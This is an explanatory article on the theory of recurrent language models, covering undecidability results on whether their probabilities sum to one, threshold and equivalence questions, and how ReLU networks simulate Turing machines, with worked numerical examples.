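# Undecidable questions about the probability distributions of recurrent language models

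## What is a recurrent language model, and what does it mean for a question about it to be undecidable?

A language model assigns a probability to every finite string of tokens, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. A recurrent language model does this by processing the string from left to right. After each token, it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which holds all the information the model retains about the text so far. It uses the hidden state to compute a probability for each possible next token. At every step, one of the possible tokens is the end marker, which ends the string.

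A few lines of algebra define a recurrent language model completely, but no computer program can correctly decide, for every such model, whether its probabilities add up to one, or whether it gives any string a probability above, say, 12%. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) proved these results and several similar ones in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*. Their proofs build on a discovery from the 1990s that a recurrent network with exact numbers can imitate any computer program. The results are relevant to AI safety because a guarantee such as "this model never gives high probability to a forbidden output" is also a claim about infinitely many strings.

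### The definition

The model of Chen and colleagues has a finite alphabet of tokens and an end marker, written EOS here. (They use a dollar sign, which also marks the start of a string.) The hidden state has a fixed number of entries, called neurons. The model's description consists of a starting state h₋₁, a square matrix W, a bias vector b(y) for each token y, and a matrix E and vector d that together turn the hidden state into scores. Every number in the description is rational, a ratio of two whole numbers, so a computer can store it exactly.

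To process a string s₁…sₙ, set s₀ to the start marker and compute, for t = 0, 1, …, n:

hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + b(sₜ))

zₜ = E hₜ + d

ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", replaces every negative entry of a vector by 0 and leaves the other entries alone. The token sₜ enters only through its bias; the matrix W is the same whatever the token. The vector zₜ holds one score for each candidate next token, including EOS. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

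p(y | s₁…sₜ) = e^zₜ(y) / (sum of e^zₜ(y′) over all candidates y′)

The probability of the whole string is the product of the predictions along the way, ending with the end marker:

R(s₁…sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁…sₙ₋₁) · p(EOS | s₁…sₙ)

The function R, which gives every finite string a number, is the model's weighted language.

A power of e is never zero, so softmax gives every token, and therefore every string, a probability above zero. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage, because practitioners usually smooth their models to remove zeros anyway. But it also means that no model of this kind can meet a safety requirement that a given output be impossible, so an achievable requirement has to set a threshold for the output's probability.

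Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) show in their university lecture notes, *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, that a product of next-token probabilities can express any probability distribution over finite strings. However, not every valid set of next-token predictions defines such a distribution, because some of the probability may go to sequences that never end.

### Two models worked out by hand

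The smallest interesting model has a single token, a, and a single neuron, and every number in its description is 0. The hidden state starts at 0 and stays there, since W·0 + 0 = 0. Both candidates, a and EOS, therefore get the score 0 at every step, and softmax gives each of them e^0/(e^0 + e^0) = 1/2. To produce a^n, the string of n copies of a, the model has to predict a exactly n times and then EOS once. That makes n + 1 factors of 1/2, so

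R(a^n) = 2^-(n+1).

The empty string has probability 1/2, the string a has 1/4, aa has 1/8, and so on. The questions above are easy to answer for this model. The probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … sum to 1, and the most probable string is the empty one, so no string has a probability above 0.6.

That model doesn't use its hidden state, but another example from Chen and colleagues does. It has three neurons and almost always produces exactly one hundred a's. The third neuron counts the steps. After n letters, the first neuron holds ReLU(n − 99) and the second holds ReLU(n − 100), so the difference between them is 0 when n is at most 99 and 1 from then on. While the difference is 0, a has score 0 and EOS has score −M, where M is a positive number the designer chooses. When the difference becomes 1, the two scores swap. The token with the higher score always has probability 1/(1 + e^-M). The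 string a^100 requires the higher-scoring token at all 101 steps, first a hundred a's and then EOS, so its probability is (1 + e^-M)^-101, which is about 0.995 for M = 10.

The counter in this network increases for as long as the string continues. Exact arithmetic with no upper limit makes that possible, and the undecidability proofs depend on such arithmetic.

### Recurrent models in current use

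Most large language models are transformers, whose attention layers read stored vectors for all the earlier tokens, so the store grows with the text. In 2025 and 2026 several developers replaced most of those layers with recurrent ones, under names such as "linear attention" and "state space model". *SinkState* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which a matrix of fixed size decays a little at each token and then gains one new term computed from that token. The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, report three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with the same ratio. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, according to the model card from Kimi. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open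 weights leadership*, reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of it. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) notes that Falcon-H1, a model from 2025, runs the two mechanisms side by side within each block. All of these models are hybrids that keep some attention because, according to the Qwen Team, a memory of fixed size has trouble reproducing direct lookup of earlier tokens. Their recurrent layers also differ from the definition above because their states are matrices and their decay rates depend on the token, so a theorem about the simple ReLU network does not automatically hold for them.

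### The questions

Four questions about recurrent language models run through everything that follows.

- Do the probabilities of all finite strings sum to one? If so, the model is consistent; many authors say "tight".
- Given a threshold c between 0 and 1, is there a string s with R(s) > c?
- Do two given models assign the same probability to every string?
- Given a forbidden set of outputs and a threshold c, is there a prompt after which the model produces a forbidden output with probability above c?

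A prompt is a string that someone gives the model. Reading a prompt x changes the model's hidden state. The probability that the model then outputs y is the product of the next-token probabilities for y and then EOS, starting from the new hidden state.

People who build language models faced the other three questions long before anyone raised them as a matter of safety. Researchers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair if one of the models assigns part of its probability to endless sequences. Endless output is also a practical problem. The Qwen Team left out the part of the attention layers that encodes a token's position and found almost no difference during pretraining, but after the later stages of training the altered model ran on without stopping much more often. A translation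 system should output the most probable string, but engineers settle for heuristic searches that may miss it. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, came to the question of sameness through interpretability. Some researchers try to explain a trained network by extracting a small finite-state machine from it, and they want to know whether the machine and the network agree.

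### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

Each of these questions has infinitely many instances, one for every model (or pair of models, or model with a threshold). A question is decidable if a single algorithm can answer every instance correctly in finitely many steps. For example, "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable because trial division works for every number. A question is undecidable if no such algorithm exists, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody has found one or that the known ones are slow.

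The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is undecidable for what we now call Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a program stops. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it stops exactly when H predicts that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D. The same construction works for any proposed H, so no program can solve the halting problem.

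The halting problem is undecidable, but it is semi-decidable, which means that a search can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". The search here consists of running the program and waiting for it to stop. If it does stop, you find out, but if it never does, you wait forever without learning that it won't.

Once one question is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever prints the word "boom". Given any program P, which we may assume prints nothing, we can build a new program that runs P and then prints "boom". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that answered the printing question for every program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To show that a new question is undecidable, we must translate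 the halting problem into the new question. A translation in the other direction would only show that the new question is no harder than the halting problem.

To prove that questions about recurrent language models are undecidable, Chen and colleagues take an arbitrary Turing machine and compute the weights of a network that runs the machine inside its hidden state. The network's probabilities sum to one exactly when the machine halts.

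Each question needs its own reduction because these networks fall outside Rice's theorem, the classical result that every non-trivial question about which strings a program accepts is undecidable. Marzouk and de la Higuera mention the theorem to explain why networks as powerful as Turing machines should be expected to be difficult to analyze. But it is about arbitrary programs, which may run forever on some inputs. A network of the kind defined above performs one update per token, so it produces a probability for every string in finite time.

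### What undecidability says about a particular model

An undecidability theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about *all* models, but a particular model may still be easy to analyse. For example, the model with R(a^n) = 2^-(n+1) belongs to the class that the theorems cover, and we analysed it completely with a few lines of arithmetic. A yes-or-no question about one fixed model is technically always decidable, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if we don't know which.

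The question can also be undecidable for an individual model, in the sense that a given system of axioms can't settle it. For every system whose proofs a computer can list and which proves only true statements about these networks, there are specific networks, with specific weights, for which it can prove neither that the probabilities sum to one nor that they don't. Otherwise, an algorithm could list the proofs until it reached the one about the model at hand, and the question would be decidable for all models. Nothing suggests that networks trained on ordinary text are among these exceptions, though the theorems don't rule it out.

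An auditor can still use a checker that may answer "don't know" but is correct whenever it gives a definite answer. A checker can also decide every case within a restricted class of models, if the restriction excludes the networks that simulate Turing machines.

### Comparing one string with a threshold

The question whether some string has probability above c is semi-decidable if a computer can always compare R(s) with c. The computer can then go through the strings in order of length, compute R(s) for each, and stop at the first one above c. The comparison is difficult because softmax involves powers of e, so R(s) is usually irrational. Calculating more digits of an irrational number can confirm that it differs from c but never that it equals c, so the calculation would go on forever if R(s) were exactly c.

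For these models there is a way around this. Fix a string s. The weights are rational, and the update uses only addition, multiplication and ReLU, so every hidden state along s is rational and so is every score. The computer can find them all exactly. Let D be a common denominator of the scores, and let x = e^(1/D). Every score is then a whole number divided by D, so every power of e in the softmax is a whole-number power of x. Multiplying out, R(s) = A(x)/B(x), where A and B are polynomials with whole-number coefficients and B(x) is positive. Write the threshold as c = p/q with p and q positive. Then R(s) is greater than, equal to or less than c according to whether

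F(x) = q·A(x) − p·B(x)

is positive, zero or negative.

Charles Hermite proved in 1873 that e is transcendental, which means that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The same is true of x, because if x were a root of such a polynomial, its power x^D = e would be a root of one too. So F(x) = 0 only when every coefficient of F is zero, which a computer can check directly. If some coefficient is not zero, then F(x) is not zero, and calculating x to more and more digits will eventually reveal the sign of F(x). Finitely many digits are enough, but this argument gives no way to know in advance how many.

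A small example shows both steps. Suppose a one-token model ignores its hidden state and always gives EOS the score 1/2 and the token a the score 1/3. The common denominator is 6, so x = e^(1/6), and the probability of the empty string is x^3/(x^3 + x^2) = x/(x + 1). To compare this probability with the threshold c = 13/24, we need the sign of F(x) = 24x − 13(x + 1) = 11x − 13. The coefficients of F are not zero, so the probability cannot equal c. Knowing that x lies between 1.181 and 1.182 puts 11x between 12.991 and 13.002, which leaves the sign undetermined. With one more digit, x lies between 1.1813 and 1.1814, so 11x is below 12.996, F(x) is negative, and the probability of the empty string is slightly below c.

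So the comparison is decidable for each string. The same method decides whether two models agree on a given string, with D as a common denominator for both models' scores. Any question about strings of at most, say, fifty tokens is therefore decidable in principle, because there are only finitely many to check. The undecidable questions range over strings of every length.

Marzouk and de la Higuera avoid this issue by defining softmax with powers of 2 instead of powers of e. If the scores are whole numbers, all probabilities are then ordinary fractions. If they are not, x becomes 2^(1/D), which *is* a root of a polynomial, X^D − 2, and the test for equality is now whether dividing F by X^D − 2 leaves a remainder of zero. Changing the base slightly alters the class of models, because converting between the two softmaxes means multiplying the scores by an irrational number, and the weights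 have to stay rational. It does not make equivalence decidable. Chen and colleagues prove with base e that no algorithm can decide whether two networks define the same weighted language, and Marzouk and de la Higuera prove with base 2 that no algorithm can decide whether a network and a probabilistic finite-state machine do.

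## How can a recurrent network run an arbitrary program?

The undecidability proofs rely on a network that can simulate any given Turing machine in its hidden state. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, showed how to build one with a fixed number of neurons. An earlier design by Jordan Pollack multiplied neuron values, and Pollack conjectured that a universal network had to do so. Siegelmann and Sontag refuted the conjecture with a network that uses only weighted sums and a clipping function σ, where σ(v) is 0 if v < 0, v if 0 ≤ v ≤ 1, and 1 if v > 1.

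### From a tape to two stacks

A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, a head positioned over one of them, and an internal state from a finite list. Its program is a finite table. For each state and symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, which way to move the head by one cell, and the next state. The machine halts when it enters a designated halting state.

The tape can be stored as two stacks, which are piles where only the top item is accessible. The right stack holds the symbol under the head and everything to its right, with the symbol under the head on top. The left stack holds everything to the left of the head, with the nearest cell on top. To overwrite the current symbol, the machine removes ("pops") the top of the right stack and adds ("pushes") the new symbol. To move the head one cell to the right, it pops a symbol from the right stack and pushes it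 onto the left one. An empty stack stands for blank tape. A network can therefore run the program if it can store two stacks and look up entries in the table.

### A stack inside one number

Siegelmann and Sontag store a stack in a single neuron, as a fraction written in base 4. The digits follow the stack from top to bottom, with 1 for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1. An empty stack is the number 0. For example, *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) encodes the stack 1110 as 3/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 + 1/256, which is 253/256.

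If q is the code of a stack, the operations are:

- top(q) = σ(4q − 2)
- nonempty(q) = σ(4q)
- push(q, a) = q/4 + (2a + 1)/4, where a is 0 or 1
- pop(q) = 4q − 2·top(q) − 1

Pushing moves every digit one place to the right and puts a new digit in front. Popping removes the front digit and moves the others one place to the left.

Suppose the right stack is 1110, with code 253/256, so that the head is over a 1, and the table requires the machine to write a 0. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4 · 253/256 − 2, which is about 1.95, and clips it to 1. Popping that symbol gives 4 · 253/256 − 2 − 1 = 61/64, the code of 110. Pushing 0 then gives 61/256 + 1/4 = 125/256, which equals 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 + 1/256, the code of 0110.

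The digits 1 and 3 leave gaps between the codes. A stack with 0 on top has a code q between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a code q of at least 3/4. So 4q − 2 is below 0 in the first case and at least 1 in the second, and clipping turns it into exactly 0 or 1. With ordinary binary fractions, no single clipped linear function could separate the two cases for stacks of every height, because the code of 0111…1 would approach 1/2 as the stack grew, while the code of 1000…0 would be exactly 1/2. A stack of zeros would also have the same code as an empty stack.

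### Choosing the right operation

The network also has to apply the operation that the table prescribes. It could do this by multiplying the result of each possible operation by a control bit, which is 1 for the right operation and 0 for the others. A weighted sum can't multiply two neurons, but clipping can do the job here. If g is a bit and v lies between 0 and 1, then

σ(v + g − 1) = g · v.

The value v passes through unchanged when g is 1, but when g is 0 the sum is at most 0, so clipping sets it to 0. Similarly, σ(g₁ + … + gₖ − (k − 1)) is 1 if all k bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

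Each state of the machine except the starting state has its own neuron, which is 1 while the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise, so the starting state is represented by all of these neurons being 0. The network combines their values with the readings from the two stacks to detect which row of the table applies. For each stack, it computes four candidates for the new code (unchanged, push 0, push 1, pop), sets three of them to 0 and adds up the results. In the 1992 construction, one step of the machine takes four updates of the network.

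In the 1995 journal version, Siegelmann and Sontag reduced this to one update per machine step, which computer scientists call real time. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements both versions, computing the network's weights directly from the machine's table, without training. The slower version uses base 4, and the real-time version uses base 40 for a machine with two stacks. The gaps between base-40 codes are so wide that one negative reading from the stacks outweighs all the positive ones, so a neuron can add up the raw readings without clipping them first.

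The journal version also contains a universal network with 886 neurons, which can run any program given to it as input. Chen and colleagues describe this network as working in real time, but Siegelmann and Sontag state the real-time result and the 886-neuron result separately. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), a machine with m states needs 10m + 30 neurons if the network may take two updates per step. The universal machine has 84 states, which makes 870 neurons, and another 16 handle input and output. So the 886-neuron network uses the slower construction. This doesn't affect undecidability, since a signal after 2T updates indicates halting just as well as one after T.

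### From clipping to ReLU

The language models of Chen and colleagues use ReLU, which cuts off negative values but has no upper limit. Two ReLU neurons can reproduce the clipping function, because

σ(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

For v = −0.5 the difference is 0 − 0 = 0, for v = 0.4 it is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, and for v = 1.7 it is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.

Chen and colleagues therefore replace every clipped neuron n by a pair, n₁ and n₂. Both have the same incoming weights, but the bias of n₂ is lower by 1, so the old value of n equals n₁ − n₂. The network doesn't need a separate step to compute this difference, because wherever the old network used n with weight u, the new one uses n₁ with weight u and n₂ with weight −u. The new network has twice as many neurons and has the form ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + b(sₜ)) that the definition of a recurrent language model requires.

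A reduction only works if a computer can translate the Turing machine into a network. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that a computer can do this in polynomial time, and that the number of neurons grows only in proportion to the size of the Turing machine.

### The halting signal

The later proofs use the construction only through the following result, which Chen and colleagues derive from the work of Siegelmann and Sontag. For every deterministic Turing machine M, there is a ReLU network with the one-letter alphabet {a} and two designated neurons, n₁ and n₂, with this property:

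- If M never halts when started on a blank tape, then n₁ − n₂ is 0 after every number of letters.
- If M halts after T steps, then n₁ − n₂ is 1 after exactly T letters and 0 at all other times.

The signal comes from the neuron for the halting state. To return the signal to 0, we can add a rule that moves the machine from the halting state to an idle state, where it stays forever. Starting on a blank tape doesn't restrict what we can compute, because for any program and input there is a machine that first writes the input on its tape and then runs the program.

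An algorithm that could determine for every such network whether n₁ − n₂ is ever 1 would solve the halting problem. Siegelmann and Sontag similarly concluded in 1992 that no algorithm can decide whether a given neuron ever takes the value 0, or whether a network without input ever stops changing. They also noted that the question about a single neuron becomes decidable if a hard threshold replaces the clipping function. Every neuron is then either 0 or 1, so the network has only finitely many states and must eventually repeat one.

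Whether the halting signal ever appears is undecidable even when the network's size and weights are fixed. We can use the universal network, which has fewer than 1,800 neurons after the conversion to ReLU, for every machine by placing the machine's program on one of the network's stacks before it starts. The instances then differ only in a single number in the starting hidden state.

### One machine step per token

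In the original construction, the network reads its input and then keeps running, without further input, until the simulated machine halts. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that the "linear time" in Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem is linear in the simulated machine's running time, so the number of updates per input symbol has no limit. Chen and colleagues call this extra time "thinking" time, which their language models lack because they perform only one update per token.

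A one-letter alphabet solves this problem. Every a adds the same bias, so the letters carry no information, and each a the network reads moves the simulated machine forward by one step. The same happens when the model generates text, because each a it emits becomes its next input, until it emits the end marker. The string a^1000 runs the machine for a thousand steps, and longer strings run it for more. A question about all strings therefore covers every possible running time.

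### Which distributions can recurrent models represent?

The simulated machine in these proofs is deterministic, but a language model defines a probability distribution. *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2023) compares recurrent models with probabilistic Turing machines, which choose each move at random from several alternatives and write symbols on a separate output tape. The probability of a string is the total probability of all runs that halt with that string on the output tape. As in a language model, the probabilities of all strings can sum to less than 1, because some runs may never end.

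Nowak and colleagues start with models that may emit an empty symbol, which does not appear in the finished string. Such a model can update its hidden state any number of times between two visible tokens. The hidden state stores two stacks, as before. The output layer uses the machine's state and the top of one stack to assign a probability to each possible symbol. The model samples a symbol from these probabilities, then updates its hidden state to carry out the machine's next move. This update is deterministic, so the construction only works for probabilistic machines in which the state, the symbol on the stack and the emitted symbol together determine the next move.

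Conversely, probabilistic Turing machines can reproduce the distribution of every model that has empty steps. The theorem in the 2023 paper establishes an exact match between the two for only a subset of the probabilistic machines, although the paper's introduction omits this restriction. The same group later acknowledged it.

Ordinary language models have no empty steps. Nowak and colleagues prove that these real-time models can simulate probabilistic machines that emit a symbol at every step and whose next move is fixed by that symbol. Such machines are strictly weaker than general probabilistic Turing machines. The models may well be able to do more, and the paper leaves their exact power open.

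These simulations require the model to produce exact rational probabilities, including zero. Softmax with rational scores can't do that. For example, two tokens get the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 only if their scores differ by the natural logarithm of 2, which is irrational. Nowak and colleagues therefore use an output function that passes the probabilities through unchanged. The undecidability proofs of Chen and colleagues keep softmax and rational scores, because they need only the halting signal, not particular probabilities.

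In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) extended the result to models that write out intermediate reasoning as symbols recording the machine's moves. A simple filter later deletes these symbols. With unbounded precision, such recurrent models and transformers can represent exactly the distributions that probabilistic Turing machines define.

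### Numbers of unbounded precision

The most important assumption is that a neuron can hold a number with any finite number of digits. The weights can be simple fractions, and the codes of the stacks always stay between 0 and 1. But each push adds a base-4 digit, which takes two bits, so a stack of a thousand symbols needs two thousand bits in a single neuron. If a machine keeps writing on new tape, the number of bits it needs grows without limit. Nowak and colleagues note that the precision needed for such a simulation grows linearly with the number of computation steps.

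Precision is unbounded here but finite at every step, so a Turing machine can calculate each hidden state exactly. It could not always do so for networks with arbitrary real weights, because an infinite sequence of digits can encode the answers to undecidable questions. Siegelmann and Sontag therefore restrict their networks to rational weights.

On real hardware, the simulation soon fails. In the real-time network that Bates built, each pop multiplies the rounding error by 40. With 64-bit numbers, only about nine pops are reliable, which is enough to check whether a string of eight brackets is balanced. With any fixed number of bits, a network has only finitely many hidden states, so it can't simulate every Turing machine.

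## Can we tell whether a model's probabilities sum to one?

The next-token probabilities of a recurrent language model sum to one at every step, but if the end marker becomes unlikely fast enough as the string grows, the model may never produce it. The probabilities of all finite strings then sum to less than one.

### How probability leaks to endless strings

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, construct a small example with one token, *a*, and one ReLU neuron. The hidden state equals t, the number of letters written so far. The score of *a* is the hidden state and the score of the end marker, EOS, is always 0, so EOS has probability 1/(e^t + 1). This is 0.5, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05 after zero, one, two and three letters. The empty string therefore has probability 0.5, *a* has 0.134, *aa* has 0.044 and *aaa* has 0.015.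 These four add up to 0.693, and all the longer finite strings bring the total to about 0.702. The model writes *a* forever with the remaining probability of 0.298.

Let pₜ be the probability of the end marker after t letters. The probability that the model has not produced the end marker after n predictions is (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)…(1 − pₙ₋₁), and the total probability of all finite strings is one minus the limit of this product. In the example, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product levels off at 0.298.

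In a second example from Du and colleagues, the end marker also becomes ever less likely, but more slowly. They replace ReLU with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + e^v), so that the hidden state is ln t at step t and the end marker has probability 1/(t + 1), counting from t = 1. The probability that a string has not ended after n predictions is 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which falls to 0, so this model is consistent. However, the average number of predictions needed to end a string is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

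The two models differ in whether their end-marker probabilities have a finite sum. If every pₜ is below 1, as softmax ensures, a one-letter model is consistent exactly when p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + … is infinite. Because 1 − p ≤ e^-p, the product of the factors 1 − pₜ is at most e^-(p₀ + p₁ + …), which is 0 if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the terms from some step onward add up to less than 1/2. The product of the corresponding factors is at least one minus that sum, so it stays above 1/2. The finitely many earlier factors are all positive, so the whole product is positive. In the first example the terms shrink like e^-t and have a finite sum, while in the second the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

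With more than one letter, the end marker's probability depends on which letters came before. Du and colleagues show that the same criterion holds if pₜ is the end marker's average probability after all strings of length t, with each string weighted by the probability that the model writes it without having stopped. That average is usually impractical to compute, since the number of strings grows exponentially with t. A simpler test is to find a function f(t) such that the end marker has probability at least f(t) after *every* string of length t. If f(0) + f(1) + f(2) + … is infinite, the model is consistent, though some consistent models fail this test.

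### Why no algorithm can decide consistency

The criterion is easy to apply when there is a formula for pₜ. But a recurrent network can compute its end-marker probabilities by running an arbitrary program, and the sum then depends on what the program does. Chen and colleagues turn this into a proof of undecidability. To the one-letter network whose halting signal is 1 only at the step T at which the Turing machine M halts, they add three neurons, all starting at 0:

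flagₜ = ReLU(flagₜ₋₁ + signalₜ₋₁)

clockₜ = ReLU(clockₜ₋₁ + 1)

boostₜ = ReLU(boostₜ₋₁ + 3 · flagₜ₋₁)

The flag changes from 0 to 1 just after M halts, then stays at 1. The clock counts steps and equals t + 1 after t letters. The boost is 0 until the flag is 1, then grows by 3 per step. The score of a is the clock, and the score of EOS is the boost minus the clock.

Suppose M never halts. The flag and the boost then stay at 0, so a has score t + 1 and EOS has score −(t + 1). The probability of EOS is 1/(1 + e^(2(t+1))), which is 0.119 for the empty string, 0.018 after one letter and 0.0025 after two. The sum of these probabilities is finite, so the model is inconsistent. The finite strings have a total probability of about 0.14, and the endless string has the rest.

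Now suppose that M halts after T steps. Up to that point the network behaves exactly as before, and the gap between the two scores widens by 2 at each step. Once the boost begins to grow, the gap narrows by 1 at each step instead, because the boost adds 3. For t > T, the score of EOS minus the score of a is

3(t − T − 1) − 2(t + 1) = t − 3T − 5.

The two scores are equal after 3T + 5 letters, where the end marker has probability 1/2. Its probability then approaches 1, so the sum of the end-marker probabilities is infinite and the model is consistent. If T = 10, for example, the model stops within the first few letters with probability about 0.14. Otherwise, it almost certainly writes between 30 and 40 letters.

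The network is therefore consistent exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that decided consistency for all recurrent language models would solve the halting problem.

Approximating the sum doesn't avoid the problem. In this family of networks, the probabilities of the finite strings sum to either about 0.14 or exactly 1, so even an algorithm that estimated the sum to within 0.4 would reveal whether M halts. Sampling can't reliably distinguish the two cases either. Suppose an auditor lets the model write up to a thousand letters per sample. About 14% of the samples stop almost at once and the rest reach the limit, and the results are practically the same whether M never halts or halts after a million steps.

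### Which answers can a search confirm?

A computer can add up the probabilities of longer and longer strings. If the true total is above 0.99, the running total eventually passes 0.99, which proves the bound. Lower bounds on the total are therefore semi-decidable. Upper bounds are not, because in the networks just described the total is below 0.99 exactly when M never halts, and no algorithm can confirm this for every such M.

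A model is consistent exactly when its total probability is above 1 − 1/k for every whole number k. A search can confirm each of these lower bounds separately, but it can't finish the infinite list. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, studied the corresponding question for probabilistic programs, which can toss coins. They proved that deciding whether such a program stops with probability one is exactly as hard as the universal halting problem, which is to decide whether an ordinary program halts on *every* input. Both problems are Π⁰₂-complete in the standard classification of undecidable problems. They are strictly harder than the halting problem, and would remain undecidable even with a device that solved it.

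In their proof, Kaminski and Katoen turn an ordinary program Q into a probabilistic one that tosses coins to pick an input, choosing input number i with probability 2^-(i+1), and then runs Q on that input. Every input has some chance of being picked, so the new program halts with probability one exactly when Q halts on every input.

The same idea works for recurrent language models with two letters, a and b. Until the first b, the network gives a, b and EOS the score 0, so each has probability 1/3. The number of a's before the first b is the input to Q. After that b, the network simulates Q on this input, ignores which letters follow, and starts the flag, clock and boost of Chen and colleagues. The string then ends with probability one if Q halts on the input, and otherwise has a positive probability of never ending. The model is therefore consistent exactly when Q halts on every input. This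 means that no search can confirm every case of consistency, or every case of inconsistency.

A finite average length is a stronger requirement, as the softplus example shows, and whether it holds is undecidable for probabilistic programs too. Kaminski and Katoen prove this with a program that simulates a program Q on one input after another and tosses a coin after each simulated step to decide whether to continue. Each time Q halts on an input, the simulating program runs 2^x extra steps, where x is the number of tosses so far. The probability of reaching that point is 2^-x, so each input on which Q halts adds at least 1 to the expected running time. The expected running time is therefore infinite exactly when Q halts on every input.

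For most purposes, it is enough to know that the total probability of all finite strings is above 0.9999. A search through the strings will prove this whenever it is true, but it can take too long. The number of strings grows exponentially with their length, and no computable function of the model's size limits how long the strings may have to be.

### Can training produce an inconsistent model?

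The undecidability proof uses networks with hand-designed weights, but Chen and colleagues also show that training does not rule out inconsistency. Their example is a network with two layers of one neuron each. The first neuron counts steps. The second subtracts 2 from the count and applies ReLU to give the score of the symbol a. The score of EOS is always 0. The probability of EOS is therefore 1/2 at the first two predictions, and then 1/(1 + e), 1/(1 + e²), 1/(1 + e³) and so on. By the criterion above, the model is inconsistent, with about 15% of its probability on the endless string of a's.

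The training set consists of the single string *a*, to which the network gives the probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that raises this probability, but here every derivative is zero, so the weights don't change. The derivatives are zero because the second neuron is inactive during both predictions, and because making *a* more likely at the first prediction would make it more likely by the same amount at the second, where the end marker should come.

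This case is very artificial. The training set has one string, training starts at the weights where it gets stuck, and the model fits its data badly. Other weights for the same two neurons would bring the probability of a as close to 1 as desired and make the model consistent. So the example shows that training does not always produce a consistent model, but it provides no evidence that the probabilities of networks trained in practice sum to less than one. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single-layer network can get stuck in the same way.

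Some older kinds of model are guaranteed to be consistent, meaning that their probabilities sum to one. Du and colleagues note that an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, is always consistent if its probabilities are the maximum-likelihood estimates from a corpus. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result for probabilistic context-free grammars, which generate sentences by expanding symbols with randomly chosen rules.

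### Models with bounded scores

In the proof of undecidability, the clock and the boost have to grow without limit. If a model's hidden state stays within fixed bounds, its scores do too, and consistency follows at once. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, give the argument. Suppose there are K tokens besides the end marker, and no token's score ever exceeds that of the end marker by more than B. At every step, the end marker's probability is then at least

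d = 1/(1 + K · e^B).

The probability that the model is still generating text after n predictions is at most (1 − d)^n, which falls to 0 as n grows, and the average number of predictions is at most 1/d.

This covers every simple recurrent network with a bounded activation function, such as tanh or the sigmoid, as Cotterell and colleagues also note. It also covers models that normalise the hidden state before computing the scores, which keeps its entries within fixed limits. In both cases we can calculate a value for B from the weights. Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is consistent, because its outputs stay within a bounded region however long the text is.

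The clipped networks of Siegelmann and Sontag are also bounded, so a softmax language model built on one is always consistent, even though these networks can simulate any Turing machine. The ability to run arbitrary programs is therefore not enough to make consistency undecidable, because the scores must also be able to grow without limit.

A model's probabilities can still sum to one if its hidden vectors grow slowly. Du and colleagues multiply the largest possible length of the hidden vector after t tokens by the largest distance between the end marker's output vector and that of any other token. If this product is at most ln t for all large t, the end marker's probability shrinks no faster than a constant divided by t. The sum of the end marker's probabilities over all t is then infinite, so the model is consistent. In their inconsistent ReLU example, the hidden vector grows like t, far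 above this limit.

The guarantee for bounded models can be almost useless in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a score gap of up to 20, the floor d on the end marker's probability is about 4 · 10^-14. The bound then guarantees a 99% chance of stopping only after roughly 10^14 tokens. A real model normally stops much sooner, but the proof of consistency doesn't show this. A useful limit on length requires a much higher floor, and the simplest way to get one is to build it into the model.

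### Finite-state and linear models

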